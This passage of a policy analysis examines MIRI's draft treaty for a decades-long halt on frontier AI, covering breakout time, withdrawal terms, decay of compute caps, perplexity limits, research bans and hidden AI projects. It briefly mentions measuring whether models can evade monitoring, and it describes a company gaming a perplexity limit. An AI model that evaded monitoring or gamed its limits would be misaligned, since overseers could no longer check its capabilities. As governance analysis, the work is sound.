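The threat of force would matter less if governments destroyed the AI chips and closed the factories that make them, since breakout would then take a decade or so. Scher and colleagues decided against this because people would lose the AI services that run on those chips, and governments would be less likely to sign. They think inspectors can track the chips and check their use, so they do not consider the extra breakout time clearly worth these drawbacks.

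How far breakout time shrinks depends on how many chips each side has. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) modelled two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances by doing its own research and by copying the leader's methods, and copying at first accounts for 81% of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it needs twelve months rather than six to catch up.

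Suppose both countries pause AI development, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that starts cheating on the first day still needs twelve months to reach the leader's level. If it starts two years into the pause, it has sixteen times as much computing power and needs only 5.7 months. The leader then has less time to detect the cheating and respond, so it needs better monitoring to deter the follower. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the pause once catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring were half as expensive, the agreement could hold for 31.8 months. If it were twice as expensive, the agreement would not be worth making.

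Gan chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, and they could easily be wrong by a large factor. The direction of the effect is harder to dispute, and even the most favourable of these figures is under three years. Article VI of MIRI's draft offers a remedy by letting the Council limit how many AI chips factories make each year. Replacing old chips without adding many new ones would keep computing power roughly level and stop most of the decline in Gan's model. In a thirty-year pause, this clause may matter more than the cap on training, but the Council doesn't have to impose a limit, and both its members would have to agree to hold back their own industries.

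Holding total computing power constant would not help much if the follower caught up with the leader in chips. In the model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12.

### Amending, leaving and ending the treaty

Only the Council can amend the treaty. It must send each proposal to every member, with its reasons and the effects it expects, and the amendment takes effect when all Council members agree. Other countries may suggest amendments, which the Council must consider but may reject. All members meet for a review conference three years after the treaty enters into force and every three years after that, which would make ten in thirty years.

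Article XV gives the treaty unlimited duration. A member may withdraw if it judges that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject threaten its supreme interests. Several arms control treaties have almost the same clause. A withdrawing member must give the technical body twelve months' notice and, during that year, help inspectors make sure that it will be unable to build forbidden AI. It must transfer every chip cluster above the limit and its equipment for making advanced chips to a recipient the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, it can still be a target of protective actions.

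A country that left because it could no longer afford the inspections might do all this, but one that left to build superintelligence would have every reason to keep its chips, and the US and China would both be very hard to force to give theirs up. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. The US and China could install switches in each other's data centres that can permanently disable the chips. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or members could keep the most important data centres in third countries. Any of these would slow breakout, but they would also give a rival some control over a country's computers while that country was keeping the rules.

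The fifteen articles do not say when the halt should end. The main text of the paper suggests conditions that "may include" the following:

- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems successfully for years;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI;
- a cautious AI project under worldwide monitoring.

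Leaders might add conditions about unemployment, concentration of power or the risk of conflict. None of this is in the treaty, so the US and China would end the halt the way they change any other limit, by agreeing to raise it. Either could refuse even after every condition had been met.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for its own end. He also considered how MIRI's suggestions might work in practice. A council of experts could judge whether there was a consensus on alignment, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent having to follow its judgment. Controls on misuse look easier to measure because officials can count incidents, but someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause incidents on purpose. A decade without incidents under limited AI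 would also be little evidence of what stronger AI might do. A worldwide project would need extraordinary cooperation and might become more powerful than some of the countries that created it. If the conditions required a particular country to take part, that country could prolong the halt by staying away.

The halt might also end long before any of these conditions were met. Scher and colleagues write that the treaty should last as long as necessary but that this "may not be practical". The two dangers they name are countries outside the treaty and secret government projects in member countries. Leaders who suspected such a project might have to choose between the risk that it succeeds and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. Scher and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well their safeguards would work.

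### What a fixed term would change

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, aims to solve the problem "for at least 20 years". In the first phase, countries pass laws and create institutions strong enough to stop anyone from building superintelligence for two decades. They then set up international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undoing those measures. Finally, scientists work out how to build powerful AI that people can control.

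The twenty-year period is a minimum, so the rules would not lapse when it ended. The number is mainly useful for testing the design, since "unlimited duration" sets no particular standard. A cap on compute that works this year but would fail in year eight does not meet a twenty-year standard. Unlike under MIRI's treaty, countries would adopt strict rules at home before the international system exists, so they would have to accept the risk of stopping before their rivals.

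A real expiry date would have larger effects. Finke expects that developers who thought the treaty would not be renewed would spend its last years preparing to race, and that everyone with an interest in the outcome would lobby governments at the same time. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one of the eight he examined, limited the size of warships and could not end before the last day of 1936. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the limits ended on the earliest possible date. The fixed term secured some fourteen years of limits, though countries broke or bent them, but it also meant that Japan knew exactly when it could leave.

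Finke proposes a treaty with an initial term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing the limits, and governments would then have to agree on its proposal. If they could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Governments would settle the question of lifting the limits much earlier than under MIRI's draft, but the plan is poorly suited to a long pause. Even if governments could repeat the extension, they would have to agree to it thirteen times to reach thirty years.

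He also recommends four months' notice of withdrawal instead of twelve. He is concerned that a country outside the treaty could suddenly obtain enough chips for a training run at the limit and start building a data centre. The fastest construction so far took about four months, and he thinks members should be free to respond before the data centre is finished. MIRI would rather stop the outsider, by force if necessary, and make leaving the treaty slow and difficult for anyone. If members cannot prevent a newcomer from building, the shorter period makes sense, but it also gives them less time to respond when the country leaving is the one they fear.

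### A route in stages

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once. Appendix C describes one possible route in six stages, without dates. The US and China begin with a joint declaration promising, among other things, not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. Each also starts counting the chips in its own country. Next they set up secure lines between officials, warn each other of large training runs, and exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems and data centres.

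In the third stage, the governments negotiate limits on training, chips and research, and test ways to verify them. The treaty takes effect in the fourth. Governments then use the time to work on alignment and on the social and political problems of advanced AI, and in the final stage they build superintelligence safely. The hotline that followed Xi's visit in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. The early measures require little of either government and are easy to abandon. The third stage is the first that requires them to give up something they want.

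Governments that disagree about a halt might still prepare for one. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper calls this building an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring that would let governments stop AI development if they decided to. Building it could take years, so it makes sense to start before governments agree to use it. In the meantime, companies would keep training more capable models and installing more chips, and a government that expected the treaty would have time to hide some of those chips.

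## A limit on training compute over thirty years

Suppose governments signed such a treaty, set its cap on training at 10^24 FLOP, and then never agreed on a change. The cap would still weaken as methods improved. If they improve by a factor of g each year, the compute needed for a fixed capability after t years is

C / g^t

where C is the compute it takes at the start. The formula also works the other way round: a developer who stays within the cap in year t gets what C × g^t would have bought in the first year.

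### How fast the cap decays

Scher and colleagues use g = 3, a historical average from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI. After ten years, a capability that once took 10^24 FLOP to train would take about 1.7 × 10^19. That is roughly what OpenAI used to train its first GPT model in 2018, and a single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do it in twelve hours. After twenty years it would take 3 × 10^14 FLOP, which the same chip could do in less than a second. After thirty it would take 5 × 10^9, which a home computer of the late 1990s could have done in about a minute.

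The later figures cannot be right. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, so 3 × 10^14 FLOP is enough to train a model with five million parameters on ten million tokens, or about 75 novels. No method could train such a model to reproduce the facts that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can, because most of those facts are not in 75 novels and would not fit into five million parameters. Progress must slow before that point, but nobody knows where.

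Algorithmic progress may slow under a cap, partly because many improvements work best in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that cuts the compute needed by a factor of four at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 at 10^20. If real techniques behave like this, a trend measured on the largest models exaggerates how quickly small computers become dangerous, though this is less reassuring about runs just under the cap.

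A newer estimate is higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) put the results of many tests on a single scale so they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10^16 after ten years, about a thousandth of what it would take at the threefold rate. Estimates based on test scores may be too high, because developers increasingly train their models for the tests and some of the questions leak into the training data.

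The rate has not been constant either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Some of this speed-up comes from more compute, so it doesn't translate directly into a higher g, but it makes three look more like a cautious figure than a worst case.

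### If governments also restrict research

These rates all come from a period when companies spent heavily on AI research. A treaty that banned most of that research would slow progress. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

If progress, measured in logarithms, is proportional to research effort, a tenth of the effort yields in thirty years what full effort would yield in three. At the threefold annual rate, the compute needed for a fixed capability then falls over the thirty years by a factor of 3^3, or 27. With 1% of the effort, it falls by a factor of only 3^0.3, about 1.4. At the sixfold rate, the factors are 216 and 1.7. All of these are far smaller than the 200 trillion that unrestricted research would give at the threefold rate, so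 restricting research does far more to keep the cap effective than any plausible choice of its starting value.

The proportional assumption may overstate the cap's effectiveness. If the people who carry on are unusually able, or if thousands of researchers today mostly duplicate each other's work, the few who remain could achieve more than their share. If progress instead depends on the square root of effort, 10% of the effort produces 32% of the progress, and the thirty-year factor rises from 27 to about 34,000. AI systems could also do much of the research themselves, and governments would then learn little about the pace of progress by counting the remaining human researchers. But ideas tend to get harder to find, and companies have kept up the pace only by adding more researchers and chips every year, so a small, constant effort might achieve less than the formula suggests.

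Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, which Scher and colleagues equate to about two years of ordinary progress. Fewer than two discoveries of that size in thirty years would produce the whole 27-fold fall. In the 1% case, if all progress came in such jumps, there would be about a one-in-six chance of a sudden 7.2-fold fall during the pause and otherwise no change, so the average fall of 1.4-fold would never actually occur. Governments might also get no warning of a jump, rather than the years of warning that a smooth decline would give them.

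A more recent case is harder to interpret. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. The model scored about eight points higher on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index than a model released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. A larger training run may explain part of the jump, and a cap would have prevented that part.

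### Cheaper chips

Better chips make the operations needed to train a model cheaper and easier to hide, even though the number of operations stays the same. Since the mid-2000s, the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two and a half years. If the trend continued, the price of the computing power of sixteen H100s would fall from about $500,000 to $31,000 after ten years, $2,000 after twenty and about $120 after thirty. Chipmakers are running into physical limits, so twelve doublings in thirty years are far from certain, but even six would bring the price below $8,000.

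A ban on better chips would stop most of this. Prices could still fall once, because Nvidia sells its chips for several times what they cost to make, and competition could reduce that margin without any technical progress.

The table combines hardware with the slower research described above, using the threefold rate. It shows the cost of matching a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train at the start. That starting cost is about $1.4 million if an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed.

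| Research effort | No better chips, year 10 | No better chips, year 30 | Better chips, year 10 | Better chips, year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of former level | $460,000 | $51,000 | $29,000 | $13 |
| 1% of former level | $1.2 million | $1.0 million | $78,000 | $240 |

If chips keep improving, a teenager could afford the training run by the end of the thirty years, even under a nearly perfect ban on AI research. Governments would have to restrict both chip development and AI research, and the chip ban looks easier to enforce.

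### What a patient cheat could do

Even a slow cluster can exceed the cap if it runs for long enough. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in the usual 16-bit number format. At 40% use, sixteen of them take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft requires permission, and about five years to reach 10^24. MIRI estimates one week and two years, using assumptions more favourable to a violator.

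On the slower estimate, a cluster of sixteen chips could not finish a forbidden training run during a three-year pause. Over thirty years it could finish six, if its owners replaced chips as they wore out. Ten such clusters working together could finish one run in about six months. Under MIRI's draft, the ten would count as a single cluster and have to be inspected, but someone would first have to notice that they were working together.

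Long training runs also make more sense when research is slow. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer who waits two years can match a five-year run in less than seven months of training, and so finish sooner. If methods hardly improve, waiting gains nothing, so it is best to start at once and run the chips for a long time. Restricting research therefore makes the cap last longer, but it also removes a reason for cheats to delay their training runs.

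Carlsmith also argues that chips that escape control altogether become more potent as algorithms improve, at least if their owners can get the new algorithms. After a 27-fold improvement, 100 hidden chips could do what 2,700 did at the start. Inspectors who missed the same number of chips every year would be missing more and more capability.

### How much room the cap leaves

Whether a 27-fold improvement matters depends on how far the cap is below the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Nobody knows that figure, but Anthropic has given some idea of how much compute the most capable models use. Kaplan (2026) wrote on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier.

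Outsiders had generally guessed higher. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said many recent gains had come from better algorithms and a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models. Anthropic had recommended 10^25 as the threshold for regulation since June, even though McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

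A model trained with 10^26 FLOP uses a hundred times as much compute as MIRI's cap allows. The table shows how long it would take for a legal run at the cap to match one, if progress is proportional to effort:

| Research effort | Threefold progress a year | Sixfold progress a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 4 years | 2.6 years |
| 10% of former level | 42 years | 26 years |
| 1% of former level | over 400 years | over 250 years |

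With no limits on research, the cap would stop working within one or two presidential terms. With research at 10%, it would outlast a thirty-year pause at the threefold rate but fall just short at the sixfold rate. Many of the Claude models used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP, which shortens all of these periods. If 3 × 10^25 FLOP was enough, the periods in the 10% row fall to 31 and 19 years. The square-root assumption shortens them much more, to 13 and 8 years even with the full hundredfold margin.

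The pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows for exceptions. The largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. He guessed that someone using the best methods of 2026 would still need about 10^26 to match the first version of Fable 5. If so, MIRI's cap would keep its hundredfold margin, the Sanders–Casar threshold of 10^25 would have a tenfold margin, and a rule set at 10^26 would have none. The tenfold margin would last about two years at the threefold rate if research continues.

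### Limiting perplexity instead

Kaplan was responding to *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare models, and eventually set limits, by how well they predict text. During pretraining, a model learns to assign a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would ban models whose perplexity falls below a certain value.

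For a pause of decades, a perplexity limit has an advantage over a cap on training operations (FLOP), because perplexity measures the result of pretraining rather than the compute used. If someone found a way to pretrain equally good models with a tenth of the compute, a FLOP cap would become ten times weaker, but a perplexity limit would be as strict as before.

But developers also improve models after pretraining, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earns a good score. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI's pretraining results hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's perplexity would have stopped almost none of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

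Other comparisons also show models with similar losses differing in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3, a model that reasons step by step before answering, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) gives scores of 130, 133 and 140 for three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses. The companies measure loss on different texts, so these numbers are better for comparing models from one company than for ranking the companies.

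Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the gap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that applies to the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress, so ten years of gains would take up to twenty. That is useful for pacing but not enough for a thirty-year halt. The limit might do less, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more money into reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this one of the dangers, since reinforcement learning brings its own alignment problems.

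Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite and it would comply with any limit. An auditor would notice this trick, but a company could find subtler ones, such as changing how it divides text into tokens. While the limit held, researchers could also keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the limit were lifted, or someone stole the methods, capability could rise very quickly.

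Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as a first step, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, and would like it much more if it also restricted research on pretraining. Kaplan would measure what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models AI already does, with outside evaluators inside the companies checking the results. These measures would probably track danger better than either FLOP or perplexity, but, like perplexity, they require access to the model. Inspectors can use a building's chips and electricity use to estimate the most compute it could supply, even if the owner refuses to cooperate, but they can't measure the perplexity of a model they don't know exists. A long pause would therefore still need a limit on compute to catch covert projects, with the other measures showing when that limit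 has become too high.

### What a lower threshold would cost ordinary users

Lowering the cap can offset its decay, but the limit on unregistered chips then has to come down too. With unrestricted research and threefold progress a year, that limit falls from the equivalent of sixteen H100s to one in two and a half years, and to a tenth of an H100, roughly the power of a good gaming computer, in less than five. With research at 10% of its former level, the same reductions take 25 and 46 years. At the sixfold rate, still with research at 10%, they take 15 and 28 years, so the rules would cover gaming computers before a thirty-year pause ended.

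Better chips could have the same effect even if nobody lowered the threshold. If the processing power of a gaming computer doubled every two and a half years, it would exceed that of sixteen H100s after about eighteen years. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary homes, raise the threshold when it needed to be lowered, or stop manufacturers from selling faster computers.

At first, the limit would affect small companies, university laboratories and film studios that own a few powerful chips. They could rent computing power from an inspected data centre, but they would have to keep paying for it indefinitely and let someone else check what they did with it. David Sacks has made a similar complaint about a much higher limit, warning that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech,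 Sacks Warns*, 2026). If AI training keeps getting cheaper relative to what start-ups can spend, a fixed threshold would cover more companies over time, though not necessarily as many as he predicts.

Later the rules would apply to gamers, students and people who edit video at home. Shops might have to record who bought a graphics card, and owners might have to accept software that reported what the card was doing. Manufacturers could instead build chips that ran only approved programs, which would restrict every user to stop a few. All of this would be hard to enforce on the hundreds of millions of machines already in people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and think it would be wrong even if they could. They would rather restrict the research that would otherwise make those computers dangerous.

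## Restricting AI research

The cap on training compute can last for decades only if research into better methods nearly stops. Scher informally guesses that a ban would leave 1% to 10% of the former research effort. This assumes that most researchers would obey the law, investors would avoid illegal businesses and the work would become disreputable. It also depends on whether people expect to be caught. Illegal research is harder to detect than a data centre because it may involve only a few people and a small number of chips.

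MIRI's draft treaty would have the technical body divide restricted research into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited research, which would be illegal. The ban would also cover funding, hosting, teaching or publishing prohibited research, so a company could not hire someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. The restrictions would apply to better ways of training general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered small clusters, and better AI chips. Work on a single application, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. That boundary would be hard to police, since a technique that makes a medical model cheaper to train may work just as well for a chatbot. The technical body could redraw the boundary as cases come up, and each country would set up a secure channel for people who accidentally discover something forbidden.

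### Who might break the ban

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with good security and a hidden data centre. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek would have the skills to continue the research, but inspectors would know where to find it and it would generally obey the law. Academics and other small groups might continue out of conviction, though they would probably make slow progress unless they found an approach that needed few chips.

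He lists 28 ways of catching or hindering them:

| Target | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Someone has to suspect the project or report it |
| Declared companies and laboratories | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, registration of research plans | Work done elsewhere stays out of sight |
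| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, monitoring of what people ask models to do | Undeclared chips stay out of reach |
| Spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Keeping models that can do AI research from being built or stolen | Little use once the tools have spread |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to work best against covert projects, and automated checks at declared sites. The hardest case is a secret data centre, where a violator could test ideas and run AI systems that generate them.

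### How visible the work is

Researchers test most of their ideas on chips, so a project that needs many chips is easier to notice. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, MIRI's Peter Barnett (2025) estimated the computing power used in the original experiments for 36 innovations found in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. By his estimate, researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more than eight H100s. The experiments for the original transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could repeat in 28 hours.

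MIRI's draft requires registration only for clusters of more than 16 H100s, so researchers could have done all this work on chips that inspectors would not visit. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight chips.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models, so developing the innovations took more compute than the figures show. The hardware used to develop a typical innovation has also roughly doubled every year, and would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028 if that trend continued. This growth might mean that ideas requiring little compute are running out, or that companies use many chips because they have them. Barnett expects researchers to use chips more sparingly if they have to.

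Small groups face another obstacle, because some of the most important improvements in training methods seem to help less at small scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that better methods made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models they could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the progress they could reconstruct at larger scales came from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run: the replacement of an older design, the LSTM, by the transformer, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a 352-fold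 advantage at the scale of 2023 models, but this figure is uncertain because the largest models they trained had only 29 million parameters.

A hidden group with eight chips might therefore invent something as important as the transformer and mistake it for a small improvement. It would need a large training run to discover the idea's importance, and the draft treaty places inspectors in the large clusters. This makes a ban easier to enforce than Barnett's count suggests, provided that no government has a large secret data centre. But over thirty years small groups could build up a stock of untested ideas, and a country that left the treaty could try them all at once.

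### Informers, interviews, auditors and code review

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher proposes a similar scheme for secret AI projects, with asylum for informants and their families. A secret government project pays no penalties, so other governments would have to fund the rewards. The draft treaty offers asylum but no money. Scher and colleagues note that a government might see the payments as bribes for its citizens to betray it.

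Whistleblowing works better the longer a project lasts and the more people it employs. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 1-in-1,000 chance of reporting it each year. A project with 100 people then has a 37% chance of staying secret for ten years and a 5% chance for thirty. A project with ten people has a 74% chance of staying secret for thirty years. These numbers are only an illustration, and a project might succeed before anyone reported it.

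Inspectors could also question the people most able to break the ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Interviewing all 5,000 once a year would take about 20 interviews per working day. Extending this to everyone who attends the top AI conferences, about 70,000 people, would take about 280 per working day. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. To prevent mistreatment, a researcher's own government could oversee the interview, but someone who worked on that government's secret project would be unlikely to confess under its supervision.

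Resident auditors would watch former AI companies and other places where legal work resembles forbidden research. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditing research would be harder, because reactors change slowly, while an auditor of research has to recognise new ideas. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has struggled to investigate companies from outside. One of its evaluators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that METR had to tie each question to a specific risk, so it could not just ask companies to describe their training in detail. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors. When METR placed someone inside a company for three weeks, that person could not discuss the work even with a manager. Auditors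 under a treaty would have legal powers that METR lacked, but companies and armies would still have secrets to protect.

Reviewing training code could catch violators when they need a large cluster. The draft treaty already makes developers submit their code for all but small training runs. A reviewer, probably an AI system, would compare the code's methods with those known before the ban. A new method that would improve general-purpose AI would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. The reviewer could report only that finding and keep the rest of the code private. Code review would not catch training on hidden chips. It would probably also get harder over time, because legal research on medical models or self-driving cars would keep producing new methods, and after twenty years reviewers would have to distinguish a long list of permitted methods from forbidden ones.

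### AI systems that already do research

If a pause began in December 2026, AI systems would already be doing much of the work of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's agents were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. At both companies, people still chose what to work on. At OpenAI, they also had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

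Scher's reasons for expecting effort to fall so far mostly apply to people, and the threat of prison does not deter AI agents. A secret project that used agents would also need fewer staff. In the example above, cutting a team from 100 people to ten raises its chance of staying secret for thirty years from 5% to 74%. Scher sees one advantage for inspectors, who can monitor AI systems much more closely than they can monitor people, and with fewer legal and moral objections.

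Restrictions on some systems may also move the work to others. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models because of early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week the computing power allocated to Astra in one kind of training fell by 59%, but researchers shifted to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. This example covers only one week at one company that wanted its research to continue, but a government that banned only a narrow set of topics could still expect researchers to move to the nearest legal ones.

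### Models nobody can recall

Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones, so even if a pause banned new releases from its first day, fairly advanced models would remain in circulation.

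Unpublished models are a problem too, because training leaves copies on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages, and a government has no known way to prove to a rival that it has deleted them all. A country could secretly keep its best model after agreeing to delete it, and rivals might not believe a country that had complied.

If such models can speed up AI research, someone with a copy could use it to develop better algorithms without starting a forbidden training run, then use those algorithms to train a stronger model on a small cluster. Governments would therefore have to control use as well as training. One way is to run software on monitored chips that scans requests and answers for AI research, much as companies already screen for other forbidden uses, though users could try to disguise their requests. Another is to build chips that run only approved models. The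 closest precedent is the copy protection on digital films and music, which Scher says has a poor record.

Neither method works on chips that inspectors do not monitor. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running its open-weight model Kimi K3. Most users would use a model that large through a cloud provider, which can keep records and check what they do. A 64-chip cluster would be well over MIRI's limit, but a user willing to accept slow output could probably run a large model on fewer chips. Sixteen H100s together have 1.28 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold a one-terabyte model. Scher and colleagues mention a lower limit of eight chips, which would prevent this until someone compressed the model to fit.

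*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares published models to encryption software rather than to centrifuges, and concludes that governments should control the hardware instead. This control might become more effective over time, because unmonitored chips wear out. If governments tracked all new chips, copies of a model would outlast the hidden chips able to run it. Ordinary computers could still become able to run the model, however, if manufacturers kept making them more powerful.

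Others doubt that control of hardware can last. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. It suggests steering AI development and cooperating on safety research, which could succeed even if other agreements failed. If this forecast is right, a research ban can only postpone the danger, though a delay of thirty years might give alignment researchers enough time.

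Barnett also sorts the ways governments could lose control by how hard they are to reverse. A state that refuses inspections may later allow them, but it is almost impossible to undo the discovery of a better algorithm or the release of a dangerous model. This is a good reason to restrict releases early, even before governments agree on other measures.

### Safety research and the supply of experts

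Alignment researchers need many of the same skills and machines as the people a ban is meant to stop, and their results can have the same effects. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as a way to make models do what people want, and it also helped turn them into commercial products. The draft treaty allows exceptions for safety work, and researchers could keep studying existing models at inspected sites. But they could not check whether their methods still work on much more capable systems, because nobody would be allowed to build them.

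A ban on automated AI research would also restrict automated safety research. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in alignment. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, but agents that can do this work at that price could still be very useful during a pause.

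Scher suggests that a treaty might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require new models to score poorly on tests of AI research. MIRI thinks this would sacrifice little, but anyone who shares Kokotajlo's hope that AIs can do alignment research would see it as blocking the quickest way to end the pause. As a compromise, governments could let AI agents work on alignment only at inspected sites, but someone would have to make sure that discoveries about how models work were not also used to build better ones.

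The pool of AI experts would change over a thirty-year pause, since a researcher who was 30 at the start would be 60 at the end. In 1994 several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center, which kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for tracking AI researchers' jobs and offering them incentives. Such measures could work well for the first generation, but younger people would not be on any list of former AI researchers and could still learn from old papers and code.

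A ban on teaching forbidden methods would leave fewer inspectors able to recognise them. MIRI's suggested conditions for ending the pause include an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, so governments would also have to train new safety researchers throughout the pause. Those researchers would understand advanced AI better than almost anyone else, so a government that decided to break out of the pause would recruit them first.

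### What happened with recombinant DNA

Scher and colleagues cite biology in the 1970s as evidence that scientists will sometimes agree to limit their own research. The controversy over recombinant DNA, which is genetic material spliced together from different organisms, began in 1971, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg of Stanford about a planned experiment with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Pollack was worried about putting the virus's genes near bacteria that live in the human gut.

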